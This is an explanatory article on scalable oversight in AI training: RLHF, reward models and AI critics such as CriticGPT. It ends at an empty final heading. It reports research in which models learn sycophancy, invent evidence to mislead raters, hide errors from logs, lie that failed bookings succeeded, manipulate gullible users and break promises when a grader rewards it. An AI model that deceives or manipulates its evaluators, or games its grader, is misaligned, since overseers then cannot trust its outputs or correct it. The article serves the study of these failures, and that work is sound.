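# Scalable oversight: using AI assistance to protect human evaluators from manipulation during training

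## Human feedback in training and the idea of assisted evaluation

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research concerned with supervising AI systems whose outputs people cannot reliably judge unaided. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, describes it as the problem of correctly rewarding an AI system's behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it. Developers train many AI models, including chatbots and coding agents, using rewards in the form of scores derived from human judgements, and behaviour that scores highly becomes more common in the model's later outputs. If the person judges wrongly, training reinforces the wrong behaviour. One proposed remedy is to give that person a second AI system as an assistant, which might point out flaws in an output, argue the other side or warn of attempts at persuasion.

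### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known way of training on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate example answers that people wrote. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. The person who judges its outputs is the evaluator, or rater.

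The policy receives a prompt and produces two or more answers. Evaluators pick the better one, or rank or grade them all. Human verdicts are slow and expensive, so developers use them to train another model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Under the usual assumption, the chance that an evaluator prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their two numbers:

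$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the evaluators' recorded choices as closely as possible. The policy then answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards the answers that scored well. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting model, which discourages it from producing strange text that happens to score highly.

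The reward model reduces the amount of human feedback that training requires. In an early demonstration, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), non-experts compared pairs of short clips of an agent playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot. Their feedback covered about 0.1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

This arrangement can go wrong because the reward model may predict the evaluators' judgments badly, or because the evaluators may themselves be mistaken. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score according to the reward model climbed while its actual game score collapsed. Fresh human feedback during training can correct such bad predictions,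 because anyone watching can see that the agent is playing badly. It helps much less when the evaluators are mistaken, since an accurate reward model then reproduces their mistake. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but an error that most evaluators make in the same direction remains, and the data cannot distinguish it from a preference.

### Feedback from AI judges and automatic checks

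In two variants, humans don't judge the individual answers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model compares the answers, often against a written list of principles, and the rest of the process can stay the same. The best-known example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check determines the reward, so there is no evaluator to sway at that step. A program compares the final answer with a key, runs tests on the code or passes a proof to a proof checker.

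*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) divides tasks into three groups by their training signal, which shows the limits of human demonstration and judgment. Some tasks, such as winning at Go, have an algorithmic signal. For others, a person can demonstrate or judge the work. The third group is "beyond human scale" and includes economic policy and the security of a large computer network. A person might be able to judge an economic policy by several years of growth figures, but that signal is very slow.

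RLAIF and RLVR still depend on people. People write the principles, choose the judge model and decide whether its verdicts are any good. They also decide which tests a program must pass, and a program can pass all of them and still be insecure in a way that no test covers. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement", and they include both RLHF and constitutional AI in this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that the economic shift towards AI feedback weakens the case for relying on human feedback as a corrective. The two positions are compatible. When fewer human verdicts steer more training, an error in one of them affects more of that training.

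### When judging is easier than producing

RLHF can teach a model things its evaluators cannot do, because recognising good work is often easier than producing it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, give the example of a robot doing a backflip. A person who could not work out the motor commands can still see whether the robot landed it. Leike and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and support it with a standard computer science problem, in which finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), most work on scalable oversight relies on evaluation being easier than production.

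Leike and colleagues concede that checking an answer is no easier than producing it for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer amounts to working it out. But they argue that the evaluator can also ask for an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to produce. That is plausible for a proof, but less so for an argument in an expert subject, where, as Irving and colleagues point out, the flaw may be too subtle for the human to detect.

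Human evaluators struggle most obviously with expert subjects. Hardly anyone can read raw machine code, and AISI gives the more everyday example of raters who cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run. Long outputs are also difficult, because a rater must read a whole novel to judge it. In other cases, the evaluator lacks necessary information, however careful they are. Irving and colleagues observe that nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin flip if the coin stays hidden. An evaluator is in much the same position if they see only an agent's final answer, with no record of whether the agent consulted the database it cites. Time pressure makes all these problems worse. Shi and colleagues argue that outputs grow longer and more complex with every generation of models, and that hurried judgements contribute errors that training then builds into the system.

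Their study also had panels of three unassisted raters answer 3,957 safety-relevant questions for which reliable answers existed. The panels were right 62.5% of the time. The researchers had picked tasks that AI models also found hard, so this figure is not an estimate of accuracy in ordinary rating work. Accuracy varied widely and was 89.7% on detailed plans for robots and similar agents that were in fact unsafe.

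Some tasks have no clear criteria, such as deciding whether a body of experiments shows that a model is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls these tasks "fuzzy" and argues that when they are hard to supervise, human approval does not indicate correctness, in which case collecting more approvals will not help.

### Error, sycophancy, deception and manipulation

Suppose a rater has twenty minutes to grade a 600-line program. The program merges two customer lists but silently drops every customer whose record lacks a date of birth. The rater misses this and gives a high mark. There could be several reasons for that mark.

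The policy may have made an honest error if it simply handled missing dates badly and nothing in its output was likely to influence the rater's view of the problem. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe sycophancy in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* as telling users what they want to hear rather than what is true or good. The policy would be sycophantic if the rater had said in the prompt that dates are never missing and the policy had agreed, although the sample file contained dozens of gaps. It would be deceptive if it had attached a note reporting a successful test on incomplete records when it had run no such test.

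Manipulation, the broadest of these terms, is any behaviour that raises the evaluator's rating by means other than improving the output. The note might manipulate the evaluator without containing a false statement, for example by flattering their experience, calling the design routine and suggesting that a line-by-line check would waste time. Sycophancy and deception are forms of manipulation whenever they raise the rating. The definition does not require intention, which makes it easier to apply because intention is very hard to establish in a language model.

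The reward model learns only from the rater's score, so an honest mistake that the rater misses is reinforced as much as a fabricated test report. If raters regularly overlook one kind of mistake, training rewards the policy for making it, and the mistake comes to work as manipulation without any plan to mislead. Christiano and colleagues warned in 2018 that an agent trained to maximise users' reported satisfaction might "maintain fraudulent appearances" or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Later experiments tested this possibility.

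### A second model beside the rater

With assistance, a second model reviews the 600 lines before the same rater does and flags three of them. Its comment on line 412 is that the filter discards any record without a date of birth. The rater can check that claim, perhaps by running the program on a single incomplete record, instead of searching the whole program for the flaw. The rater then gives the program a lower mark, the reward model learns from that mark, and the policy receives less reward for similar programs.

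An assistant that finds flaws in this way is called a critic. Another form of assistance is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge. AISI describes the common strategy as reducing hard problems to easier ones where human judgement is reliable. For the program, this works only if the assistant finds the real flaw, the rater can check its note, and the rater does not treat the 597 unmarked lines as approved.

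The idea of assisted evaluation developed between 2016 and 2018. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) introduced the term scalable oversight with the example of an office-cleaning robot. The robot's designers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. No one has time to do that for every training example, so the robot learns from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and it can satisfy those by hiding the mess under a rug. The user could still find the mess by lifting the rug, so the difficulty at this stage was mostly the time that inspection takes. The proposed solutions were largely ways to make the most of a small number of careful inspections, and none gave the user an AI system to help with them.

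Irving and colleagues considered people's ability to give feedback rather than its cost. In the easiest tasks they described, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour. In harder tasks, the person can only recognise it, and in still harder ones, the person cannot judge the behaviour until something points out its flaws. A reported flaw may itself be mistaken, as may the objection to it, and so on, so they proposed debate.

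In the same year, Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into smaller ones, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the results. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the improved model helps with the next round. The method worked on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. But in all five, a hand-written algorithm took the person's place. The experiments show that the training loop can work but, as the researchers say, they don't test whether people can break up real tasks.

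Recursive reward modelling, from Leike and colleagues, is the proposal closest to the assisted program rater. A user trains one agent with ordinary feedback, then uses it to help evaluate a second, more capable agent, and so on. For example, to train an agent that writes fantasy novels, the user might rely on assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow the development of the characters. Each assistant's task must be simpler than the task being evaluated. Together, the assistants must also cover everything that matters, because the agent being trained may behave undesirably in any respect that nobody assesses. The proposal left open whether the mistakes of early assistants grow or fade along the chain.

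By 2022, the definition of scalable oversight had come to include an emphasis on ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Adoption has lagged behind theory, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

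### The human side of the problem

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, AISI researchers and their co-authors (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) argue that making AI systems behave as people prefer is largely a problem about human judgement, and that the cognitive and social sciences have a major part in solving it. People's judgements are used at every stage, from curating data and stating preferences to auditing finished systems and monitoring them in use. The researchers see the central challenge as amplifying those judgements so that they stay reliable as AI systems produce more behaviour to monitor and increasingly operate beyond unaided human expertise.

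They name five bottlenecks, and the rater with the 600-line program could run into all of them. Judgement is biased and depends on context, so the same program may get a better mark if the previous one was terrible. Values are plural and contested, and two raters who agree about what the code does may still disagree about whether speed is worth a loss of clarity. Attention and throughput are limited, and this may be the rater's twentieth program of the day. Counterfactual reasoning is also limited, and spotting the fault on line 412 requires imagining a customer file that isn't on the screen. Finally, raters can verify only what their expertise allows, so a rater who barely knows the programming language can verify little of the program.

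An assistant that marks suspect lines most directly helps with raters' limited attention and expertise, and it can supply the missing test case. It cannot settle what raters should value. It could reduce or increase bias, because its choice of lines to mark also influences where the rater looks.

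## How training on human approval can teach a model to manipulate

An assistant is only worth adding if the approval of an unaided evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour, and simple arithmetic shows when it does. Let $a$ be the share of the policy's answers that are correct, $p$ the chance that the evaluator accepts a correct answer, and $f$ the chance that the evaluator accepts a wrong one, known as the false positive rate. The policy's average approval is then

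$$\text{expected approval} = a\,p + (1-a)\,f$$

The policy can raise this total by being right more often or by making its wrong answers harder to reject. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Case | $a$ | $p$ | $f$ | Expected approval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.66 | |
| Five more points of accuracy | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
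| More persuasive wrong answers | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| The same persuasion, with an assistant | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

Making wrong answers more persuasive gains four times as much approval as the extra accuracy does, although the policy is wrong as often as before. If an assistant helps the evaluator catch enough flaws to keep $f$ at 0.35, the gain from persuasion falls to 0.02, and the extra accuracy gains more. This assumes that the assistant doesn't change $p$. An assistant that raised many false alarms would also make the evaluator reject good work.

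At these starting values, one point of accuracy adds $(p-f)/100$, or 0.006, while one point of $f$ adds $(1-a)/100$, or 0.004. Persuasion still adds more in the table because a change of style might raise $f$ by thirty points, while real improvement comes slowly. On harder tasks, once accuracy drops below 40%, a point of $f$ adds more than a point of accuracy. Persuasion also weakens the incentive to improve accuracy, because at $f = 0.6$ the same five points of accuracy add only 0.015.

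This can happen without any intention to deceive. If raters accept faulty programs slightly more often when the programs come with a confident note about testing, training makes such notes more common. But the formula doesn't show how far $f$ moves in real training, or how easily training finds the answers that move it.

### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

An evaluator who sees only an agent's final answer can have a high false positive rate, however careful they are. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mathematically analyses this problem, which is called partial observability.

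In their model, the policy produces a sequence of events $s$ with true value $G(s)$. The human sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B$ about which events could have produced it. They then judge the sequence by its average value under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Standard RLHF treats the human's choices as if they reflected $G$, so with unlimited comparisons it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, and trains the policy to produce events that look good. Lang and colleagues call the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$ the overestimation error, and the amount by which it falls short the underestimation error.

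Their main theorem compares the policy that looks best with the policy that is best, in cases where the two differ and events fully determine each observation. The policy that looks best must produce more overestimation than the best policy, less underestimation, or both. It has a higher apparent value and a lower true value, so the gap between the two is larger than for the best policy, and that gap equals overestimation minus underestimation.

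In "deceptive inflation", a model's behavior looks better and evaluators overestimate it more. In "overjustification", evaluators underestimate the behavior less, but at the expense of its true value. The researchers illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week and needs only fifteen minutes to report last week's work. If the student spends the whole hour on the report, the adviser learns more about the past week, but they have no time to plan the next one.

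Both failures can be expressed using the variables in the approval formula. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth 0, and the evaluator either accepts or rejects each answer, then average overestimation is $(1-a)f$ and average underestimation is $a(1-p)$. Inflation means that more wrong answers pass. Overjustification means that the model gives fewer correct answers, but a larger share of them pass.

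The worked examples involve an agent that installs software and an evaluator who reads only the log. In one, the agent can run a command in a way that suppresses error messages, so an empty log might mean that it never attempted the installation, or that the installation failed and the agent hid the error. If the evaluator thinks hiding is unlikely enough, RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors. Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't always help. In the other example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and an evaluator who takes an empty log to mean the agent did nothing teaches it to print long logs that nobody wants. Lang and colleagues ran both examples with a synthetic evaluator, and the learned behaviour switched almost exactly where the theory predicted.

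The researchers also tried giving the learning algorithm the evaluator's exact beliefs. Across four configurations, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the informed version found it three times, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. The informed version failed in the remaining configuration because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can reveal that the evaluator objects to the suppression. In practice, nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly, either. As one alternative, the researchers suggest letting the evaluator question the policy about what happened, but getting reliable answers is also difficult.

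### What human preferences reward

Human evaluators may prefer a wrong answer even when they can read everything, and sycophantic answers are the best-studied example. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%, in the case of Llama 2.

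To find out whether human feedback encouraged this, the researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, and a statistical model used the labels to predict the workers' choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though no feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6%. The workers also tended to prefer truthful responses.

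A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The sycophantic answers were more persuasive than everyday ones because the researchers told a model to write them and picked the best of 4,096 attempts. The test therefore measures how far skilled persuasion can sway judges.

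More recent work has weakened the idea that people generally reward flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is good behaviour. They used an AI grader to score how strongly responses validated users' claims in three datasets of human choices. In HH-RLHF, people preferred the more validating response 35.5% of the time and the less validating one 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where volunteers vote on competing chatbots, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected choices from people in five countries.

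These gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate, but not always. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured validation by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators disfavoured it by 2.3 points. So the false positive rate depends heavily on whom developers ask and how they ask. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach the model to associate agreement with reward more broadly.

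It is unclear how much sycophancy comes from RLHF. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning then increased some forms of it, whereas choosing the answer the reward model scored highest, from up to 32 candidates, reduced others. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier researchers found sycophancy in models trained without RLHF, but that the finding did not replicate on OpenAI's base models. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), the evidence that RLHF strengthens sycophancy is mostly observational and rarely separates the effect of the learned reward from that of the training algorithm.

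Developers may not notice when preference data is bad. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went undetected. In a separate experiment, Wu had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of the labels to halve the reward signal, but the standard accuracy measure for reward models hardly changed.

### Training on simulated users

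A training experiment can show how rewarding approval changes a model's behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, and the researchers trained it towards the conversations those users rated best and away from the ones they rated worst.

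The conversations were of four kinds. In one, users tempted by drugs, violence or theft wanted encouragement. In another, the model tried to make a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users tended to react badly when told about it. The other two involved political questions and advice on risky decisions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The model encouraged a chef with a history of overdose to take heroin before a critic's visit, and it told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

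The researchers had instructed the simulated users to reward such behaviour, so it is less surprising that the model learned it than that the model targeted it so precisely. In a further test, only 2% of the users seeking support were "gameable", meaning that they gave positive feedback to harmful answers. The model could read notes about each user's personality, and it learned to behave harmfully with the gameable users and appropriately with nearly everyone else. For example, it praised a man described as independent for facing up to his anger and suggested that he look for its causes. When the notes described the same man as gullible, it blamed his family and staff and told him to assert his dominance.

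In the approval formula, $f$ is an average over evaluators. The 2% result shows why this average can mislead, because a policy that can tell evaluators apart may exploit the few who are easy to sway while the average barely changes. Williams and colleagues argue only that a small minority of real users are plausibly this easy to sway, and the 2% figure is not an estimate of how many.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Mixing in safety data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm, but it backfired in the booking task, where the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them. For instance, it suggested that a user worried about subtitles at a film festival try a shorter film first, and it never mentioned the error.

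Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change in the manipulative models. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores matched those of the original model. Adding safety data to the training improved the scores but left the harmful behaviour in place, so anyone relying on those tests would have wrongly concluded that the safety training had worked.

### A disputed experiment with real evaluators

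Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the false positive rate with real people. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages from a dataset called QuALITY and argue for its answers, and another to write programs for APPS, a set of coding problems. The evaluators were 35 freelancers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers determined which answers were actually correct using answer keys for the questions and extensive tests for the programs.

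Human evaluators measured the results but did not supply the reward during training. For QuALITY, the reward came from reward models trained on earlier human judgements, one specific to the task and one based on Chatbot Arena votes. For APPS, the policy earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The researchers chose these tests to stand in for human evaluators because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

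After training, human approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points across the three set-ups, while correctness barely improved. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that people judged correct, rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on QuALITY with the task-specific reward and from 29.6% to 47.9% on APPS. The question-answering model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for. A detector that had caught deliberately trained sabotage almost perfectly did no better than chance on these errors.

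Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in a 2026 reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that major bugs may explain a significant portion of these findings. On QuALITY, the reward model never received the passage each question was about. The policy received a version cut so short that, by their estimate, it lacked the information to answer almost nine in ten questions. A policy has little to improve except its persuasiveness when it cannot find the right answer and the reward model cannot check it.

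They then corrected the QuALITY experiment that used the general reward model by giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer base model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from about 50% to about 70%, and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again, so the missing text cannot be the whole explanation, and the original effect may be fragile for other reasons. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the programming experiment, where shortened inputs affected about a third of the problems.

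Wen's team replied that flawed supervision was part of the design, since people in a hurry can't check long passages either. Many rating jobs are like that, but this doesn't explain why the policy should be unable to read the passage. The human measurements still show that those models misled people. They are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such models, and the 24.1-point figure should not be used to estimate its usual effect. The programming result is somewhat more reliable, though nobody has tested it with the problems fixed. Carroll also co-led the experiments with simulated users, so the criticism does not stem from doubt that the incentive to manipulate exists.

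### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case involving real users is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

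OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy of a GPT‑4o update to several changes that had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. One of the changes was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had given a simpler explanation, that the update relied too much on short-term feedback.

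Some of OpenAI's expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its scores on standard evaluations were generally good, no pre-release check specifically tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company gave more weight to the positive results and launched the update. A trial that measures whether users like a model has the same weakness as training on their approval, since the score rises whether the answers get better or merely more pleasing.

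The episode shows that feedback from real people can contribute to this failure in a major product. It is unclear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

### Models that track what the grader rewards

A policy can exploit its judge without representing the judge, as in the example of the confident notes. Some models seem to go further. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, studied "reward-seeking". A reward-seeking model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, which may come from a narrow habit, such as always skipping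 difficult tests. A reward-seeking model may behave impeccably if it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour.

That second possibility makes reward-seeking hard to detect, because a reward-seeking model produces the outputs its developers want whenever the grader is right. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader by training two copies on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one set, the grader rewarded a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other set reversed the two preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style that the grader rewarded in its documents, the size of the difference between the copies measures reward-seeking.

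The team applied this to several stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The tendency to side with the grader grew over the run, while differences between other authorities changed comparatively little. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then faced a task that required it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

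The method also gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to reward-hack raised its average difference from 33 to 86 points, though a second model trained to reward-hack changed far less. The companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a simpler example. A user asked o3 for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even ones, and o3 answered 4.

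All the graders in this work were automated or fictional, so it provides no evidence about the manipulation of human evaluators, but it is relevant to how much improving evaluation can achieve. When a grader judges correctly, a reward-seeking model and one that shares its developers' aims may earn the same reward, in which case training would not favour either. Højmark and colleagues warn that punishing bad behaviour may only teach a reward-seeking model more about what its grader can detect.

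## AI critics that point out flaws to the evaluator

An AI critic is the simplest form of assistance because it needs no opponent or exchange of arguments. OpenAI tested critics with paid human evaluators on summaries in 2022 and on computer code in 2024.

### From objection to training signal

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) illustrates the process with a small programming task. A user wants a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a directory called /safedir. The policy, a version of ChatGPT, writes a function that finds the file's full path and checks whether it starts with "/safedir".

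The critic receives the request and the code, and comments on particular lines. One comment is that the check is insecure because a user could get around it with a similarly named directory. The evaluator can test this with one example, /safedir_old/passwords.txt, which starts with the right characters but lies outside the directory. The objection is correct, so the evaluator lowers the rating, which becomes training data for the reward model.

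The same critique also listed as a flaw that the function opens files only for reading, although the user hadn't asked for anything else. The evaluator has to dismiss comments like this, or the policy loses reward for a flaw that doesn't exist.

Checking a stated flaw takes far less work than searching for one. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a logic puzzle in which the solver must set variables to true or false so that every condition in a long list holds. Finding a violated condition can mean reading the whole list, but checking a reported violation only requires looking up the values of the three variables in that condition.

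A confirmed objection proves that an output is flawed, but the output may still be flawed if the critic finds nothing. Some objections are also hard to check. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) described several occasions at OpenAI when an AI reviewer's comment looked wrong until an hour of investigation showed it was right. A rater with twenty minutes would probably have dismissed those comments. For some questions, there may be no simpler check. Saunders and colleagues give the example of how to solve climate change, which raises complex economic questions that may depend on predictions about the climate.

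### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues trained their critic mainly by imitation. Labellers wrote summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and then criticised the model's summaries. The model learned to do both. It also learned to predict whether an answer contained a flaw and whether a critique was valid and helpful.

In the main experiment, labellers looked for flaws in summaries written by the model, by people trying to write good ones, and by people who had deliberately included a subtle flaw. Some labellers worked alone, while others saw up to eight of the model's critiques. The assisted labellers produced about 50% more critiques. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 54% and 5.6 for unassisted labellers.

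Assisted labellers may have reported more flaws simply because they believed whatever the critic wrote. The deliberately misleading summaries provide a better test because their writers knew what was wrong with them. Unassisted labellers found the intended flaw 27% of the time and assisted labellers 45%. The writers judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest. Even with help, labellers missed more than half of the intended flaws, on a task the researchers considered fairly easy for people.

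The researchers also asked whether a model that can tell an answer is poor can explain why. They compared three abilities by their effect on the quality of the final answer:

- **Generating:** the model writes one answer.
- **Detecting:** the model writes two answers and keeps the one that its own flaw detector prefers.
- **Explaining:** the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

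If using a model to detect flaws produces better answers than using its critiques, the model has information about flaws that the critiques don't convey. Saunders and colleagues found such a gap for summaries and a logic puzzle, and the reverse for addition and reading comprehension. The gap for summaries did not narrow with larger models. Part of this gap may be harmless, since a detector could recognise a careless labeller's writing style without identifying a specific mistake. The more worrying possibility is that a policy might produce flaws that the model can detect but that a critic built from the model cannot describe.

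A more encouraging result was that, as models got larger, their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster than the summaries became harder to criticise. All these models had learned by imitation, and the researchers did not know whether the trend would hold under reinforcement learning.

### CriticGPT and deliberately inserted bugs

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that critiques code. This requires people to rate the critiques, but a rater who hasn't noticed a bug can't mark a critique down for missing it.

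The team therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. For each bug, contractors wrote a description as if they had found it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts, though the team did not strictly enforce this. They then compared three AI critiques with one based on their own description. They rated each critique on its overall quality and on whether it caught the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, invented problems or raised trivial ones. The team trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score well on it.

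Raters agreed more often about critiques when they had a known bug to refer to, and critics trained only on code without inserted bugs performed much worse. But people don't insert the same bugs that models produce, and CriticGPT learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a later benchmark for models that check mathematical solutions, avoids this mismatch by using only mistakes that leading models made naturally.

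Contractors preferred the AI critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs. The critics also caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about fifty minutes on each example. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to people making fewer comments, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

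The advantage was smaller for naturally occurring bugs, where contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. An earlier rater had already caught these bugs, so the test excluded the natural mistakes that people overlook. CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints less often than ChatGPT did, but much more often than people did.

In the team condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. A second contractor preferred the team's critiques to those of unassisted people 60% of the time. The teams were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone, but they invented fewer problems. McAleese and colleagues present this as an improvement on the critic's own performance. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study,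 cites the same work as a case in which the team failed to outperform the AI. Both descriptions fit the results, because the contractors mostly removed the critic's mistakes and found few extra flaws.

OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is biased in the critic's favour because the first group contained only answers the critic had flagged, and the critiques may also have persuaded some reviewers to be too harsh.

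In one set of experiments, researchers directly measured whether critiques made people's verdicts more accurate. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem, one correct and one wrong, and had twenty minutes to choose between them without running the code. Critiques did not help significantly. The researchers suspected that an imbalance in computing effort was the cause, because they had sampled many solutions to find one that worked but gave the critic only one attempt at each. They also did not train a policy on assisted ratings. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data, and acknowledged that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own.

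### Critics since CriticGPT

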